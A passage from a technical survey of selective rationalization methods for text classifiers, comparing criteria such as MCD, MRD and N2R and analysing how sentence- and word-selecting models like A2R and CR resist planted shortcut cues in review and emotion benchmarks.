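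Training adds a reward for high scores to the usual prediction loss and length penalty. Each score requires another run of the predictor, so CR checks only a random sample of the selected words. Long texts still take a lot of computation, and Zhang and colleagues kept only beer reviews of up to 120 words. They suggest scoring clauses or sentences instead of words.

In a simulation, two numbers determine the label, and a third is a noisy copy of the first. On ordinary test data, all three predict no better than the first two, but the first two have a higher average score because removing the copy changes little. CR can therefore drop a redundant correlated feature. But both probabilities in the score come from a predictor that learned from the same data as the selector. If the predictor associates city names with low ratings, removing "Tokyo" from a one-star review lowers the probability of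 the right label, so "Tokyo" gets a high score.

The main shortcut experiment uses Beer-Biased's planted punctuation at an 80% agreement rate, but only in the training and validation reviews. In the table, "marks" is the share of planted marks the model selected on the validation set, and F1 is again the overlap with the gold rationales. All values are percentages.

| Model | Aroma: marks | Aroma: accuracy | Aroma: F1 | Palate: marks | Palate: accuracy | Palate: F1 |
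|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 97.4 | 79.0 | 18.4 | 55.7 | 72.0 | 18.6 |
| INVRAT | 40.3 | 84.0 | 27.9 | 7.2 | 76.5 | 22.5 |
| CR | 37.9 | 85.0 | 37.8 | 3.0 | 73.0 | 23.8 |

CR selected the fewest punctuation marks on both aspects, but INVRAT came close even though its environments were not designed to relate to the punctuation. Zhang and colleagues built them from estimated ratings for other aspects of the beer. The ranking also depended on tuning. When FR, the model with a shared encoder, trained for half as many epochs, it beat CR on palate in both overlap (32.6) and accuracy (76.3%).

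The test set also made the shortcut fairly harmless, because it left out the marks instead of reversing them. The original design selected nearly every mark on aroma, yet its accuracy was only 3.4 points lower than when it was trained without marks. Reversed marks would probably have lowered its accuracy more. Zhou and colleagues later tested CR on anti-test sets.

### Does the unselected text add anything?

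Other methods use the text that the selector leaves out. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes the minimum conditional dependence (MCD) criterion, which says that the remaining text should add no information about the label beyond what the rationale provides.

Their example has a smell sentence, a taste sentence and a label for smell. Behind them is a hidden variable, the brand's reputation, which is good or bad with equal probability. Each sentence matches the reputation 90% of the time, and the label matches the smell sentence 90% of the time. The taste sentence then agrees with the smell sentence in $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of reviews, and with the label in

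$$0.82 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.1 = 75.6\%$$

of them. Taste predicts the label without influencing it. But for a reader who already knows that the smell sentence $S$ is favorable, the taste sentence $T$ is worthless:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=1, T=1) = P(Y=1 \mid S=1, T=0) = 0.9.$$

The smell sentence, by contrast, still helps predict the label once the taste sentence is known. If the taste sentence is favorable, the probability of a positive label is either 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the smell sentence.

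In the causal graph, taste is connected to the label only through reputation and then smell. Fixing the smell sentence blocks this path, which makes taste and the label d-separated. Liu and colleagues prove that if the label has no causal effect on the text, the unselected text is d-separated from the label exactly when the rationale contains all the label's direct causes. The length penalty then has to keep unnecessary text out of the rationale.

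The method applies the criterion by training one predictor on both the full text $X$ and the rationale $Z$. It trains the selector to make the two predictions agree by minimizing the KL divergence between $P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(Y \mid Z)$, plus the length penalty.

This is closer to the MMI criterion than it looks. If the predictor's probabilities are exact, the average divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid Z)\right)\right] = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X) = I(Y;X) - I(Y;Z).$$

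The selector can't change $I(Y;X)$, the information the full text gives about the label, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing $I(Y;Z)$. Both criteria therefore have the same best rationale. In the example, the smell sentence also scores higher under MMI, with 0.53 bits compared with 0.20 for the taste sentence.

MCD can still help by making training easier. Its predictor always trains on the full text, so it depends less on the selector's early choices, much as in A2R. An experiment that supports this explanation began by training the selector to pick the opening word of texts with one label and skip it in texts with the other, so that the predictor could read the label from the mask. At the strongest setting on palate, the original design reached 87.6% accuracy, but its overlap with the gold rationales was 8.8. MCD's accuracy was lower, at 84.2%, but its overlap was 63.1.

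MCD also worked with BERT, which often fails as a selector. On appearance reviews, the overlap was 87.1 for MCD, 29.8 for FR and 14.7 for the original design. Liu and colleagues warn that results with large pretrained models are very sensitive to tuning.

### Treating shortcuts as noise

A selector can get stuck on the taste sentence even if the smell sentence is the better choice. If it initially selects a remark about the bottle, switching to the taste sentence lowers the loss. In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) want to remove this reward for moving from irrelevant text to a shortcut. They argue that penalties such as INVRAT's can remove it only at exactly the right weight. Shortcuts still give a lower loss than irrelevant text if the weight is too small, while too large a weight makes irrelevant text start to compete with the evidence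 for selection.

Their criterion, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), selects the text whose removal changes the prediction most. If $X_{-Z}$ is the text without the rationale, the selector maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid X_{-Z})\right)\right].$$

Removing the taste sentence leaves the smell sentence in place, so the probabilities don't change. Removing the remark about the bottle doesn't change them either. For the reputation example, with exact probabilities, the criteria have these values in bits:

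| Selected sentence | MMI (higher is better) | MCD (lower is better) | MRD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Taste | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Bottle | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The first two columns always add up to 0.53, so MMI and MCD both rank taste above the bottle. Only MRD treats them alike.

It works poorly when a text repeats its evidence. If a review contains both "The broth was superb" and "I have never had better soup," removing either sentence changes little because the other remains. A selector with room for one sentence may then get almost no reward for choosing real evidence.

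The next table shows F1 overlap with the gold rationales for the original design, MCD and MRD on beer reviews with correlated aspects. Scores are averaged over five random starts.

| Share of text selected | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 60.0 / 63.9 / 65.7 | 43.5 / 65.8 / 68.1 | 52.4 / 53.1 / 63.5 |
| About 20% | 73.5 / 82.3 / 84.1 | 67.7 / 72.8 / 73.6 | 47.0 / 50.5 / 54.1 |
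| About 30% | 70.3 / 73.4 / 73.5 | 53.9 / 60.4 / 61.2 | 34.0 / 42.9 / 43.0 |

MRD had the highest overlap in all nine settings. Its median improvement over MCD was 1.8 points, though Liu and colleagues emphasize the 10.4-point improvement on palate.

The table also shows a much smaller lead for MCD on palate than the 2023 paper reported. That paper compared MCD's score of 53.1 with 24.0 for the original design, a figure copied from earlier work. The original design scored 52.4 in the rerun, which cuts the lead from 29 points to less than one. On aroma, MCD still leads by 22 points, although the original design's scores there varied widely between random starts.

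These scores also come almost entirely from positive reviews. According to the 2023 paper, the annotated reviews include 923 positive and 13 negative for appearance, and 785 positive and 20 negative for palate, so a selector could work badly on negative reviews with little effect on its overlap score. High overlap does show that the selector found comments on the right aspect, but neither paper's main experiments reverse the correlation between aspects to test whether predictions remain accurate.

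MRD's predictor trains on the full text and on what remains after removing the rationale, never on the rationale alone. A developer who wants the exclusion guarantee would therefore have to train a separate predictor on the selected text. MRD's main results also don't include accuracy.

### When the label shapes the text

The causal argument for MCD and MRD requires that the label doesn't influence the text. Liu and colleagues consider this realistic because annotators usually label finished texts. They mention colored digits as an exception because the experimenters choose the color after the label. The label also influences the openings in Zhou and colleagues' Yelp reviews.

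Ordinary reviews may violate the assumption too. The same person rates the beer and writes the review, and may already have a rating in mind when writing the closing verdict. Chang and colleagues treat the overall impression as an effect of the smell rating in their own example from the same kind of beer data.

Suppose a review has only two sentences. The broth sentence matches the label 90% of the time. The opening, chosen after the rating, matches it 95% of the time and has no other connection to the broth sentence. The opening adds 0.30 bits about the label when the broth sentence is already known, while the broth sentence adds only 0.12 bits when the opening is known. With room for one sentence, MCD and MRD would select the opening, as MMI would.

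Allowing a longer rationale doesn't solve the problem for MCD. The unselected text then adds no information about the label only if the rationale includes both sentences, so MCD would select the shortcut along with the real evidence. CR has a similar difficulty, because removing the opening makes a predictor trained on these reviews less certain of the right label.

### Selecting what the network can use

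In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) replace the selector's objective for a different reason. They want the selector to find the whole rationale, but MMI gives it little reward for finding the last part. If a selector has already found "The food is very delicious," adding "and I like it very much" barely improves the prediction. In a test on aroma reviews, they replaced part of the gold rationale with random words from the same review. Once more than about 60% of the rationale was intact, restoring the rest improved accuracy and loss only slowly.

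Their alternative, N2R, relies on a property of neural networks. Inputs with features that a network has learned tend to produce internal representations with a large norm (the length of the vector), while unfamiliar inputs produce smaller ones. The predictor still learns from the labels, but the selector minimizes

$$-\log \lVert \mathrm{Enc}(Z) \rVert_2,$$

where $\mathrm{Enc}(Z)$ is the predictor's internal representation of the rationale. In the same test, the norm kept growing as more of the real rationale returned.

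N2R improved the overlap with gold rationales over the original design on all four text datasets, from 66.5 to 72.7 for beer appearance, from 65.8 to 68.7 for aroma, from 46.8 to 48.6 for hotel service and from 35.6 to 39.8 for cleanliness. N2R also scored higher than A2I, the attack-based correction. Adding the MMI loss back to the selector's objective raised the overlap further, to 75.2 for beer appearance. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two objectives help at different stages, because the norm gives only a weak signal until the selector has found some of the evidence.

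N2R does not rely on any assumption about what caused the labels, so it cannot identify a shortcut. A predictor that has learned to use city names should produce a large representation for "Tokyo", which would reward the selector for choosing it. The reported experiments measure accuracy and overlap on ordinary test data, in which no shortcut is reversed.

### Finding shortcut words

Another option is to identify the misleading words explicitly. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) introduces Shortcuts-fused Selective Rationalization (SSR), which first collects words that may be shortcuts. Two training strategies then discourage the model from building rationales out of these words or relying on them for its predictions. SSR also creates additional training texts by replacing the suspected words with random or related ones.

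Even a small set of annotated rationales can help identify possible shortcuts without dividing the data into environments. Suppose annotators mark only "The broth was superb," but a selector trained without annotations picks "Tokyo," and the classifier still predicts the right label from it. The mismatch suggests that "Tokyo" may be a shortcut. Seeing the same pattern with other city names would strengthen that suspicion.

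Such a comparison assumes that the annotators marked all the real evidence, but they might stop after finding enough to justify the label. If they leave out "the staff were kind," the comparison could wrongly identify "kind" as a shortcut. It would also miss a shortcut inside the marked text, such as the city name in "The broth in Tokyo was superb."

The choice of replacement word also matters. In Zhou and colleagues' data, replacing "Tokyo" with a related word such as "Osaka" would keep the link between cities and low ratings, while a random word could break it. If the shortcut is one particular name, a related word could be enough to break the link.

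### Changing the data instead of the criterion

Plyler, Green and Chi keep the MMI criterion unchanged in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (2022) and try to weaken misleading signals in the training data. They use label-specific generative models to produce counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the training texts. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) builds on this work by shuffling rationales between documents to create counterfactuals. The augmentation happens outside model training, so it can use almost any method for finding rationales.

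A simplified version shows why this could help. Suppose the broth sentence matches the label in 90% of reviews, and the opening matches it in 80%. For every review, a program makes a copy, replaces the broth sentence with one from a review with the opposite label, and gives the copy that opposite label. The new broth sentence matches the new label 90% of the time. The opening is unchanged, so it matches the new label in 20% of the copies. Across originals and copies, the opening matches in 50% of cases and no longer helps to predict the label.

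But this works only if the program replaces the right sentence. If the first selector chose the opening, the same procedure preserves the opening's 80% match and reduces the broth sentence's to 50%, which removes the real evidence and leaves the shortcut as the best remaining choice.

Between these extremes, the result depends on how often the first selector correctly picked the broth sentence. If it did so in a share $q$ of reviews, independently of which sentences match the label, then in the combined data the broth sentence matches the label at a rate of $0.5 + 0.4q$ and the opening at a rate of $0.8 - 0.3q$. The broth sentence, which was the better predictor in the original data, remains so only if $q$ is above about 43%.

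*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* reports rationale precision, the share of selected text that belongs to the gold rationale, on real reviews and texts generated by language models. Precision shows whether the selector finds the evidence that the augmentation is supposed to preserve, but it doesn't measure how accurate the classifier remains when the shortcut is reversed.

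## Which types of shortcut does sentence selection block?

Zhou and colleagues tested two select-then-predict models, A2R and CR, on anti-test sets for seven types of shortcut, ranging from a single word to the style of a whole text. A2R, which selects sentences, was almost unaffected by the planted city and country names, but it was more vulnerable to some of the other shortcuts than an ordinary BERT classifier was.

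### Seven shortcuts in three datasets

The benchmark uses three classification tasks:

- **Yelp** has reviews with one to five stars, all equally common. The main version has 9,500 reviews for training and 10,000 for testing.
- **Go Emotions** has short comments labeled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement, with 1,619 for training and 680 for testing.
- **Beer** has comments on a beer's palate with four possible ratings, from 0.4 to 1.0. Zhou and colleagues kept only sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, then added comments on aroma or appearance as a distraction.

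The first five shortcuts in the table apply to Yelp and Go Emotions, and the last two apply to Beer, which makes twelve combinations.

| Shortcut | What goes with a high label | What goes with a low label |
|---|---|---|
| Single term | "Honestly" at the start of a random sentence | No such word |
| Synonyms | One of 15 phrases, such as "frankly speaking" | No such phrase |
| Category | An opening sentence that names a country | The same opening with a city |
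| Register | Formal language: "The beer exhibits remarkable equilibrium" | Casual language: "damn dead flat" |
| Author | Shakespeare's style: "Hark! A brew of wondrous balance" | Hemingway's style: "The mouthfeel? A damn mess." |
| Concept occurrence | An added comment on aroma, good or bad | An added comment on appearance, good or bad |
| Concept correlation | An added comment that praises the aroma | An added comment that criticizes the aroma |

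The language model Llama2-70b rewrote every text for the two style shortcuts. The other shortcuts leave the original sentences in place and add a word, a phrase or more sentences.

A strength setting $\lambda$ controls how closely the cue follows the label in the training data. On Yelp, the probability that a review contains "honestly" is $\lambda$ times 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% for one to five stars, so at $\lambda = 0.6$, 60% of five-star reviews contain the word. Zhou and colleagues trained models at $\lambda$ values of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 but tested them all at $\lambda = 1$.

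The anti-test set usually reverses these probabilities. For concept correlation, it instead pairs each palate comment with an aroma comment whose rating is two levels away, so a palate comment rated 0.4 appears with an aroma comment rated 0.8. A model that relied only on the aroma comment would almost always be wrong.

### Smaller gaps and lower scores

The next table gives macro F1 on the normal test set and the anti-test set, followed by the gap between the two scores. All models were trained at full strength. CR selects words rather than sentences.

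| Dataset and shortcut | BERT | A2R | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, single term | 0.625 / 0.314 / 0.310 | 0.536 / 0.438 / 0.098 | 0.533 / 0.324 / 0.208 |
| Yelp, synonyms | 0.634 / 0.431 / 0.203 | 0.508 / 0.459 / 0.049 | 0.523 / 0.370 / 0.153 |
| Yelp, category | 0.652 / 0.318 / 0.334 | 0.505 / 0.501 / 0.004 | 0.556 / 0.383 / 0.172 |
| Yelp, register | 0.612 / 0.397 / 0.215 | 0.511 / 0.191 / 0.320 | 0.516 / 0.413 / 0.103 |
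| Yelp, author | 0.605 / 0.271 / 0.334 | 0.489 / 0.127 / 0.362 | 0.496 / 0.280 / 0.216 |
| Go Emotions, single term | 0.834 / 0.353 / 0.481 | 0.530 / 0.380 / 0.150 | 0.483 / 0.175 / 0.308 |
| Go Emotions, synonyms | 0.826 / 0.489 / 0.337 | 0.528 / 0.367 / 0.161 | 0.446 / 0.286 / 0.160 |
| Go Emotions, category | 0.845 / 0.418 / 0.427 | 0.461 / 0.450 / 0.011 | 0.669 / 0.322 / 0.346 |
| Go Emotions, register | 0.805 / 0.313 / 0.491 | 0.509 / 0.220 / 0.289 | 0.582 / 0.397 / 0.185 |
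| Go Emotions, author | 0.642 / 0.192 / 0.451 | 0.393 / 0.077 / 0.316 | 0.485 / 0.253 / 0.232 |
| Beer, concept occurrence | 0.786 / 0.658 / 0.128 | 0.663 / 0.474 / 0.188 | 0.680 / 0.620 / 0.060 |
| Beer, concept correlation | 0.905 / 0.694 / 0.211 | 0.775 / 0.610 / 0.165 | 0.781 / 0.570 / 0.212 |

A2R had a smaller gap than BERT in nine of the twelve cases, but a higher anti-test score in only five. All five involve added words or sentences: the single term and category shortcuts on both datasets, and synonyms on Yelp. In the other four cases with a smaller gap, A2R scored lower than BERT on both test sets, and its gap was smaller only because its score had less room to fall.

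CR's gap was smaller than BERT's in eleven cases, and its anti-test macro F1 was higher in six. CR had higher accuracy than BERT on ten of the twelve anti-test sets. The difference between the two measures suggests that CR's errors are concentrated in certain labels, which lowers macro F1 more than accuracy.

### Why A2R ignores the city names

A2R's gap for the category shortcut on Yelp was only 0.004. Zhou and colleagues suggest this may be because A2R excludes the opening as irrelevant, since the whole cue is in one sentence.

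The selector can drop the cue because it is in a separate sentence, but that doesn't explain why training would favor doing so. The reason is probably that the opening is a weak predictor. At full strength, a review that opens with a country has five stars with probability $1/(0 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1) = 0.4$, and a review that opens with a city has one star with the same probability. These figures are calculated from the way the dataset works and are not reported in the paper. A predictor that receives only the opening can therefore be right at most 40% of the time. A2R reached about 50% on both test sets, so the selector gains accuracy by choosing real evidence over the opening.

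Training minimizes the prediction loss rather than the number of errors, so the amount of information each sentence provides also matters. The opening provides 0.48 bits about the rating. A sentence that allows 50% accuracy provides at least 0.32 bits, and at least 0.82 bits if every wrong prediction is off by exactly one star. Mistakes about star ratings tend to be small, so the evidence is probably more informative than the opening, but accuracy alone doesn't guarantee it.

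Unlike a selection model, BERT uses the whole text, so any information about the label in the opening can lower its loss. Selection helps here because space in the rationale is limited, and including the cue can mean leaving out evidence.

This also means the result might not hold for a stronger cue. A choice between "country" and "city" can indicate only two of the five ratings, so it can't give more than 40% accuracy on Yelp, however reliable it is. In a task with two equally common labels, the same kind of opening could match the label every time. A2R's training would then favor selecting it. The benchmark doesn't include such a case.

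Zhou and colleagues don't report which sentences A2R selected, and their analysis of which words influence predictions covers only other models. The scores allow a rough estimate of how often A2R relied on the opening. A model that relied only on the opening would get 40% on the normal test set and 0% on the anti-test set, a difference of 40 points. A2R's accuracy differed by 0.4 points, which would fit relying on the opening in about 1% of reviews.

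That estimate assumes that A2R could use the opening when it selected it. The test names never occur in training, so a model that had only memorized names would do badly on both test sets and show no gap between them. But A2R's accuracy of 50.5% is about the same as the 50.2% it reached on unmodified reviews after training with the weakest version of "honestly," so it probably wasn't often selecting openings it couldn't use.

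### When the cue comes with the evidence

When the shortcut word "honestly" is in the same sentence as the evidence, a sentence selector has to keep or drop both. A2R's gap for this shortcut on Yelp was 0.098, much larger than its gap for the category shortcut but less than a third of BERT's.

Selection probably helps here by making the cue less visible. In a ten-sentence review, a selector that ignored "honestly" would pick the sentence containing it only one time in ten. The predictor would rarely receive the word, whereas BERT's input always includes it. The word's absence would also reveal little, because it might be in another sentence. However, the selector can also learn to pick the sentence with "honestly," which might contain both evidence and the cue. Short texts have fewer sentences without the cue to choose from, which fits A2R's larger gap of 0.150 on Go Emotions.

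With the synonym shortcut, A2R's gap on Yelp was only 0.049. BERT's gap was also smaller than with the single-term shortcut, so part of the difference may come from the models having to learn 15 phrases instead of one word.

Sentence selection cannot separate a style cue from the evidence, because style is in every sentence. On Yelp, A2R's gaps were 0.320 for register and 0.362 for author, both larger than BERT's.

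With the author shortcut, A2R's anti-test accuracy was 16.1%, below the 20% expected from guessing at random among five ratings. Its normal accuracy was 48.7%, while style alone would give 40%. A2R may depend on style more than BERT does because a single sentence contains less real evidence than a full review. Its much smaller network may also be worse at using that evidence. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

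Weakening the style shortcut helps BERT much more than A2R. The table shows the macro F1 gap on Yelp at training strengths of 1, 0.8 and 0.6:

| Shortcut | BERT | A2R | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single term | 0.310 / 0.081 / 0.023 | 0.098 / 0.038 / 0.019 | 0.208 / 0.062 / 0.034 |
| Category | 0.334 / 0.077 / 0.045 | 0.004 / 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.172 / 0.025 / 0.015 |
| Register | 0.215 / 0.096 / 0.038 | 0.320 / 0.209 / 0.081 | 0.103 / 0.062 / 0.036 |
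| Author | 0.334 / 0.120 / 0.068 | 0.362 / 0.261 / 0.129 | 0.216 / 0.086 / 0.049 |

At a strength of 0.8, A2R's gap for both style shortcuts was more than twice BERT's. A2R's advantage on the single term also shrank as the shortcut weakened, and at 0.6 the two models had almost the same gap. BERT improves sharply once the training data contain some counterexamples. At 0.8, a fifth of five-star reviews open with a city, compared with none at full strength.

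CR had the smallest gaps for the style shortcuts. It selects individual words, so it could keep "excellent" and leave out "dost" and "thine." Selecting individual words may also explain why it did worse than A2R on the category shortcut. A word selector can take "Tokyo" and "superb" together, whereas a sentence selector with limited space only has room for one of them. These explanations fit the scores, but the models also differ in their training methods and network sizes.

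Rewriting a review in a different style could change the opinion it expresses, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the label might no longer fit some middling reviews. They had GPT-4 rate how well the rewritten texts preserved the original attitude. On Yelp, the average was 5.00 out of 5 for Hemingway's style and 4.12 for Shakespeare's. Llama2-7b lost only 0.030 on the register shortcut and 0.054 on the author shortcut, so the rewritten reviews must still contain enough evidence for a stronger model to use. Changed opinions are therefore unlikely to explain A2R's large gap.

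### A separate comment that A2R does not ignore

A2R was more vulnerable than BERT to the concept occurrence shortcut, with a gap of 0.188 compared with 0.128. The cue in this shortcut is a comment on aroma or appearance, which is separate from the palate comment. Only the cue's topic is misleading, since its sentiment is unrelated to the palate rating. The result suggests that a sentence selector can't drop every cue that appears in a separate sentence.

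The incentive can't explain this failure. If the four ratings are equally common, knowing whether the added comment is about aroma or appearance gives at most 50% accuracy. A2R's normal accuracy was 68.9%, so the palate comment should be the better choice.

A2R's accuracy was 15.5 points lower on the anti-test set than on the normal test set. If A2R selected only the palate comment in some reviews and only the added comment in the rest, this drop would correspond to selecting the added comment in about 31% of reviews, because that comment would give 50% accuracy on the normal test set and 0% on the anti-test set. This is only an illustration, since the real selections may include parts of both comments.

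Such an error rate would be plausible, because A2R also has trouble finding palate comments in ordinary beer reviews. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, only 64.2% of the text A2R selected for palate was also marked as evidence by human annotators. Comments on aroma and palate use similar language, and either can mention malt, bitterness or sweetness. "I wrote this review in Tokyo" is much easier to distinguish from an opinion because it always has the same wording and never describes the product.

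Sentence selection therefore seems to protect against a shortcut only if the shortcut is in a separate sentence, the selector can tell that sentence from the evidence, and the evidence is the better predictor. A2R's disadvantage on this shortcut disappeared at a weaker link strength of 0.8, where A2R and BERT both had a gap of 0.054.

The concept correlation shortcut gives a selector much less reason to choose the right comment, because at full strength the aroma comment always has the same rating as the palate comment. A2R's gap was smaller than BERT's (0.165 compared with 0.211), but its anti-test score was also lower (0.610 compared with 0.694). Neither model can have relied mainly on the aroma comment, since its anti-test score would then be close to zero. The palate comments may have been easier to classify.

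### What the protection costs

A2R resisted the category shortcut but performed poorly overall. On Go Emotions, it had a gap of only 0.011 and an anti-test score of 0.450, barely above BERT's 0.418. Llama3-8b had the same gap but an anti-test score of 0.767.

A2R does better in that comparison on accuracy than on macro F1, scoring 63.2% on the anti-test set against 33.7% for BERT. The difference between the two metrics suggests that A2R handles the common emotions much better than the rare ones. But Llama3-8b was also well ahead in accuracy, at 87.3%.

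The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two Llama models and AFR on the normal test set and then on the anti-test set. AFR trains BERT in the ordinary way, then retrains its last layer with more weight on the examples BERT handles badly.

| Dataset and shortcut | BERT | A2R | AFR | Llama2-13b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, single term | 63.4 / 36.4 | 53.3 / 43.6 | 64.1 / 36.9 | 72.7 / 16.9 | 72.6 / 67.0 |
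| Yelp, synonyms | 63.5 / 44.8 | 50.7 / 45.7 | 64.2 / 43.9 | 48.3 / 38.7 | 70.2 / 69.1 |
| Yelp, category | 65.0 / 38.1 | 50.5 / 50.1 | 64.2 / 39.4 | 72.6 / 64.8 | 71.3 / 69.2 |
| Yelp, register | 60.8 / 41.5 | 51.0 / 21.2 | 60.3 / 42.0 | 70.3 / 61.0 | 69.5 / 61.0 |
| Yelp, author | 60.4 / 33.3 | 48.7 / 16.1 | 60.0 / 33.6 | 67.4 / 56.8 | 65.5 / 55.6 |
| Go Emotions, single term | 91.4 / 20.3 | 69.0 / 50.2 | 90.2 / 20.8 | 76.1 / 55.3 | 83.9 / 49.3 |
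| Go Emotions, synonyms | 91.0 / 50.2 | 66.5 / 43.4 | 90.4 / 25.5 | 84.9 / 82.2 | 88.1 / 61.1 |
| Go Emotions, category | 91.5 / 33.7 | 64.1 / 63.2 | 89.8 / 47.7 | 84.0 / 83.2 | 88.1 / 87.3 |
| Go Emotions, register | 89.1 / 30.2 | 67.5 / 25.9 | 88.6 / 28.6 | 86.9 / 39.2 | 88.4 / 45.2 |
| Go Emotions, author | 73.7 / 18.7 | 59.6 / 7.7 | 73.4 / 19.4 | 65.0 / 29.6 | 74.8 / 17.6 |
| Beer, concept occurrence | 78.8 / 66.4 | 68.9 / 53.4 | 76.7 / 61.8 | 78.8 / 77.0 | 78.9 / 77.0 |
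| Beer, concept correlation | 91.2 / 69.5 | 78.9 / 62.0 | 89.5 / 66.9 | 80.0 / 70.9 | 77.9 / 50.1 |

Accuracy is the safer measure for the Llama models because some of their macro F1 scores on Yelp can't be right. With the single term, Llama2-7b had an accuracy of 71.9% but a macro F1 of 0.514, which can't be that low at this accuracy when the five ratings are equally common. The average may have included two extra labels for invalid answers, each with a score of zero, since five sevenths of 0.719 is 0.514.

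Llama3-8b was more accurate than A2R on ten of the twelve anti-test sets. On the other two, A2R led by less than a point for the single-term shortcut in Go Emotions and by 12 points for concept correlation. Llama3-8b was still vulnerable to style shortcuts, and on Go Emotions the author shortcut lowered its accuracy from 74.8% to 17.6%.

A larger Llama model wasn't always more robust. On the Yelp author shortcut, Llama2-13b lost 10.6 points and Llama2-7b lost 5.6. Llama2-13b's collapse on the Yelp single-term shortcut is less meaningful, because the appendix shows a division error where the variance between runs should be, which suggests there was only one run. The model also classified only 17.6% of unmodified reviews correctly, so something else probably went wrong in training.

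AFR performed much like BERT in most cases. It improved most clearly on the Go Emotions category shortcut, raising anti-test accuracy from 33.7% to 47.7%, but with synonyms it did much worse than BERT. AFR needs training examples that contradict the shortcut, and when the shortcut is at full strength, no examples with the highest or lowest label do.

A2R's protection is most useful when a shortcut's link to the label reverses. If the link merely disappears, BERT, the vulnerable full-context model, is still slightly ahead. For example, when the choice of country or city in Yelp reviews has nothing to do with the rating, the data correspond to an even mix of the normal and anti-test sets. A model's expected accuracy is then the average of its scores on the two sets, which is 50.3% for A2R and 51.6% for BERT.

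In the single-term experiment, none of the unmodified Yelp reviews contains "honestly," so BERT's shortcut tends to push its predictions toward low ratings. BERT still classified 54.0% of these reviews correctly, compared with 48.1% for A2R.

### Selection or network size?

A2R and BERT differ in more than selection. A2R has about 2 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), BERT has 110 million, and CR has 219 million. Zhou and colleagues kept the settings from A2R's original code. In the original experiments, A2R used a small recurrent network with pretrained word vectors, while BERT had already learned from large amounts of text.

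Small networks are still normal in this field. In their main experiments on A2I in 2025, Liu and colleagues used word vectors and recurrent networks, adding BERT only as a supplement. The choice of network can matter as much as the method. On a set of movie reviews, *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* lists an overlap with human annotations of 24.1 for Lei and colleagues' design with a recurrent network and 32.2 for a BERT version. A2R reached 34.9 with a recurrent network. The comparison is only approximate because the BERT figure comes from another group's implementation.

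Network size could affect the category result. To use this shortcut on the test sets, a model must recognize names that weren't in the training set as cities or countries. BERT learned a lot about such names in pretraining, and A2R's small network may be worse at recognizing them. If so, an equally small full-context model might also have a small gap, even though it selects nothing. A2R did learn the style shortcuts, so its network can learn some spurious cues, but those shortcuts don't require recognizing new names, because words like "thou" and "doth" recur from text to text.

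Testing an ordinary classifier with A2R's recurrent network, and A2R with BERT, would help separate the effect of selection from that of the network, but Zhou and colleagues report neither experiment. CR offers a partial check because its size suggests that it has two BERT-sized components. It cut BERT's category gap on Yelp from 0.334 to 0.172, so selection can reduce reliance on this shortcut without a small network. But CR selects words and uses a different training objective, so it doesn't show whether sentence selection with BERT would close the gap.

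CR's results also suggest that A2R's low scores aren't only due to its small network. After training with the weakest version of "honestly," CR classified 52.2% of unmodified Yelp reviews correctly, close to A2R's 50.2% and well below BERT's 61.0%. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from selecting a small part of the text, or from the difficulty of learning to do so.

### Later tests of similar shortcuts

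Later work reuses parts of the benchmark or builds similar shortcuts, but mostly for full-context models. In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) turned two of the tasks into two-label problems. For the author shortcut, they kept only Yelp reviews with two or four stars. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and cue.

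Ordinary BERT scored 92.0% overall and 85.0% in its worst group on the author shortcut, and 95.4% and 90.0% on concept occurrence. These drops are much smaller than in the original benchmark, probably because the tasks are easier and the data contain more counterexamples. For example, about a quarter of the two-star training reviews were in Shakespeare's style, which usually went with four stars. Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment once and didn't test A2R, CR or any other select-then-predict model.

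Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) also found strong effects of style, using a different dataset, in *Generative vs Discriminative?*. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite short movie-review sentences, mostly using Gen Z slang for positive ones and Shakespearean language for negative ones. When the style matched the label in 90% of training examples, BERT's worst-group accuracy was about 27%. The worst-group accuracy of a GPT-2 model that classified each text by how likely it was under each label was nearly zero.

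Kasa and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models, although they say they assigned styles at random in the test data. With four groups of roughly equal size, a model that scores near zero in one group can't exceed about 75% overall, so the 90% figure may come from data that kept the training correlation. The experiment still suggests that style can mislead full-context models, but it doesn't include rationale selection, so it can't confirm A2R's particular weakness.

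*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses two tasks that would test sentence selection well. In one, the model judges whether a solution to a math problem is correct, and the shortcut is a final sentence such as "I think this solution is correct." A selector could leave that sentence out if the solution itself predicted the label better than the sentence did and the selector could learn to judge the solution. In the other, the model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut is the person's gender. Names and pronouns can reveal gender in almost any sentence of a biography, including the one that describes the person's work.

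## What happens when misleading text is added only at test time?

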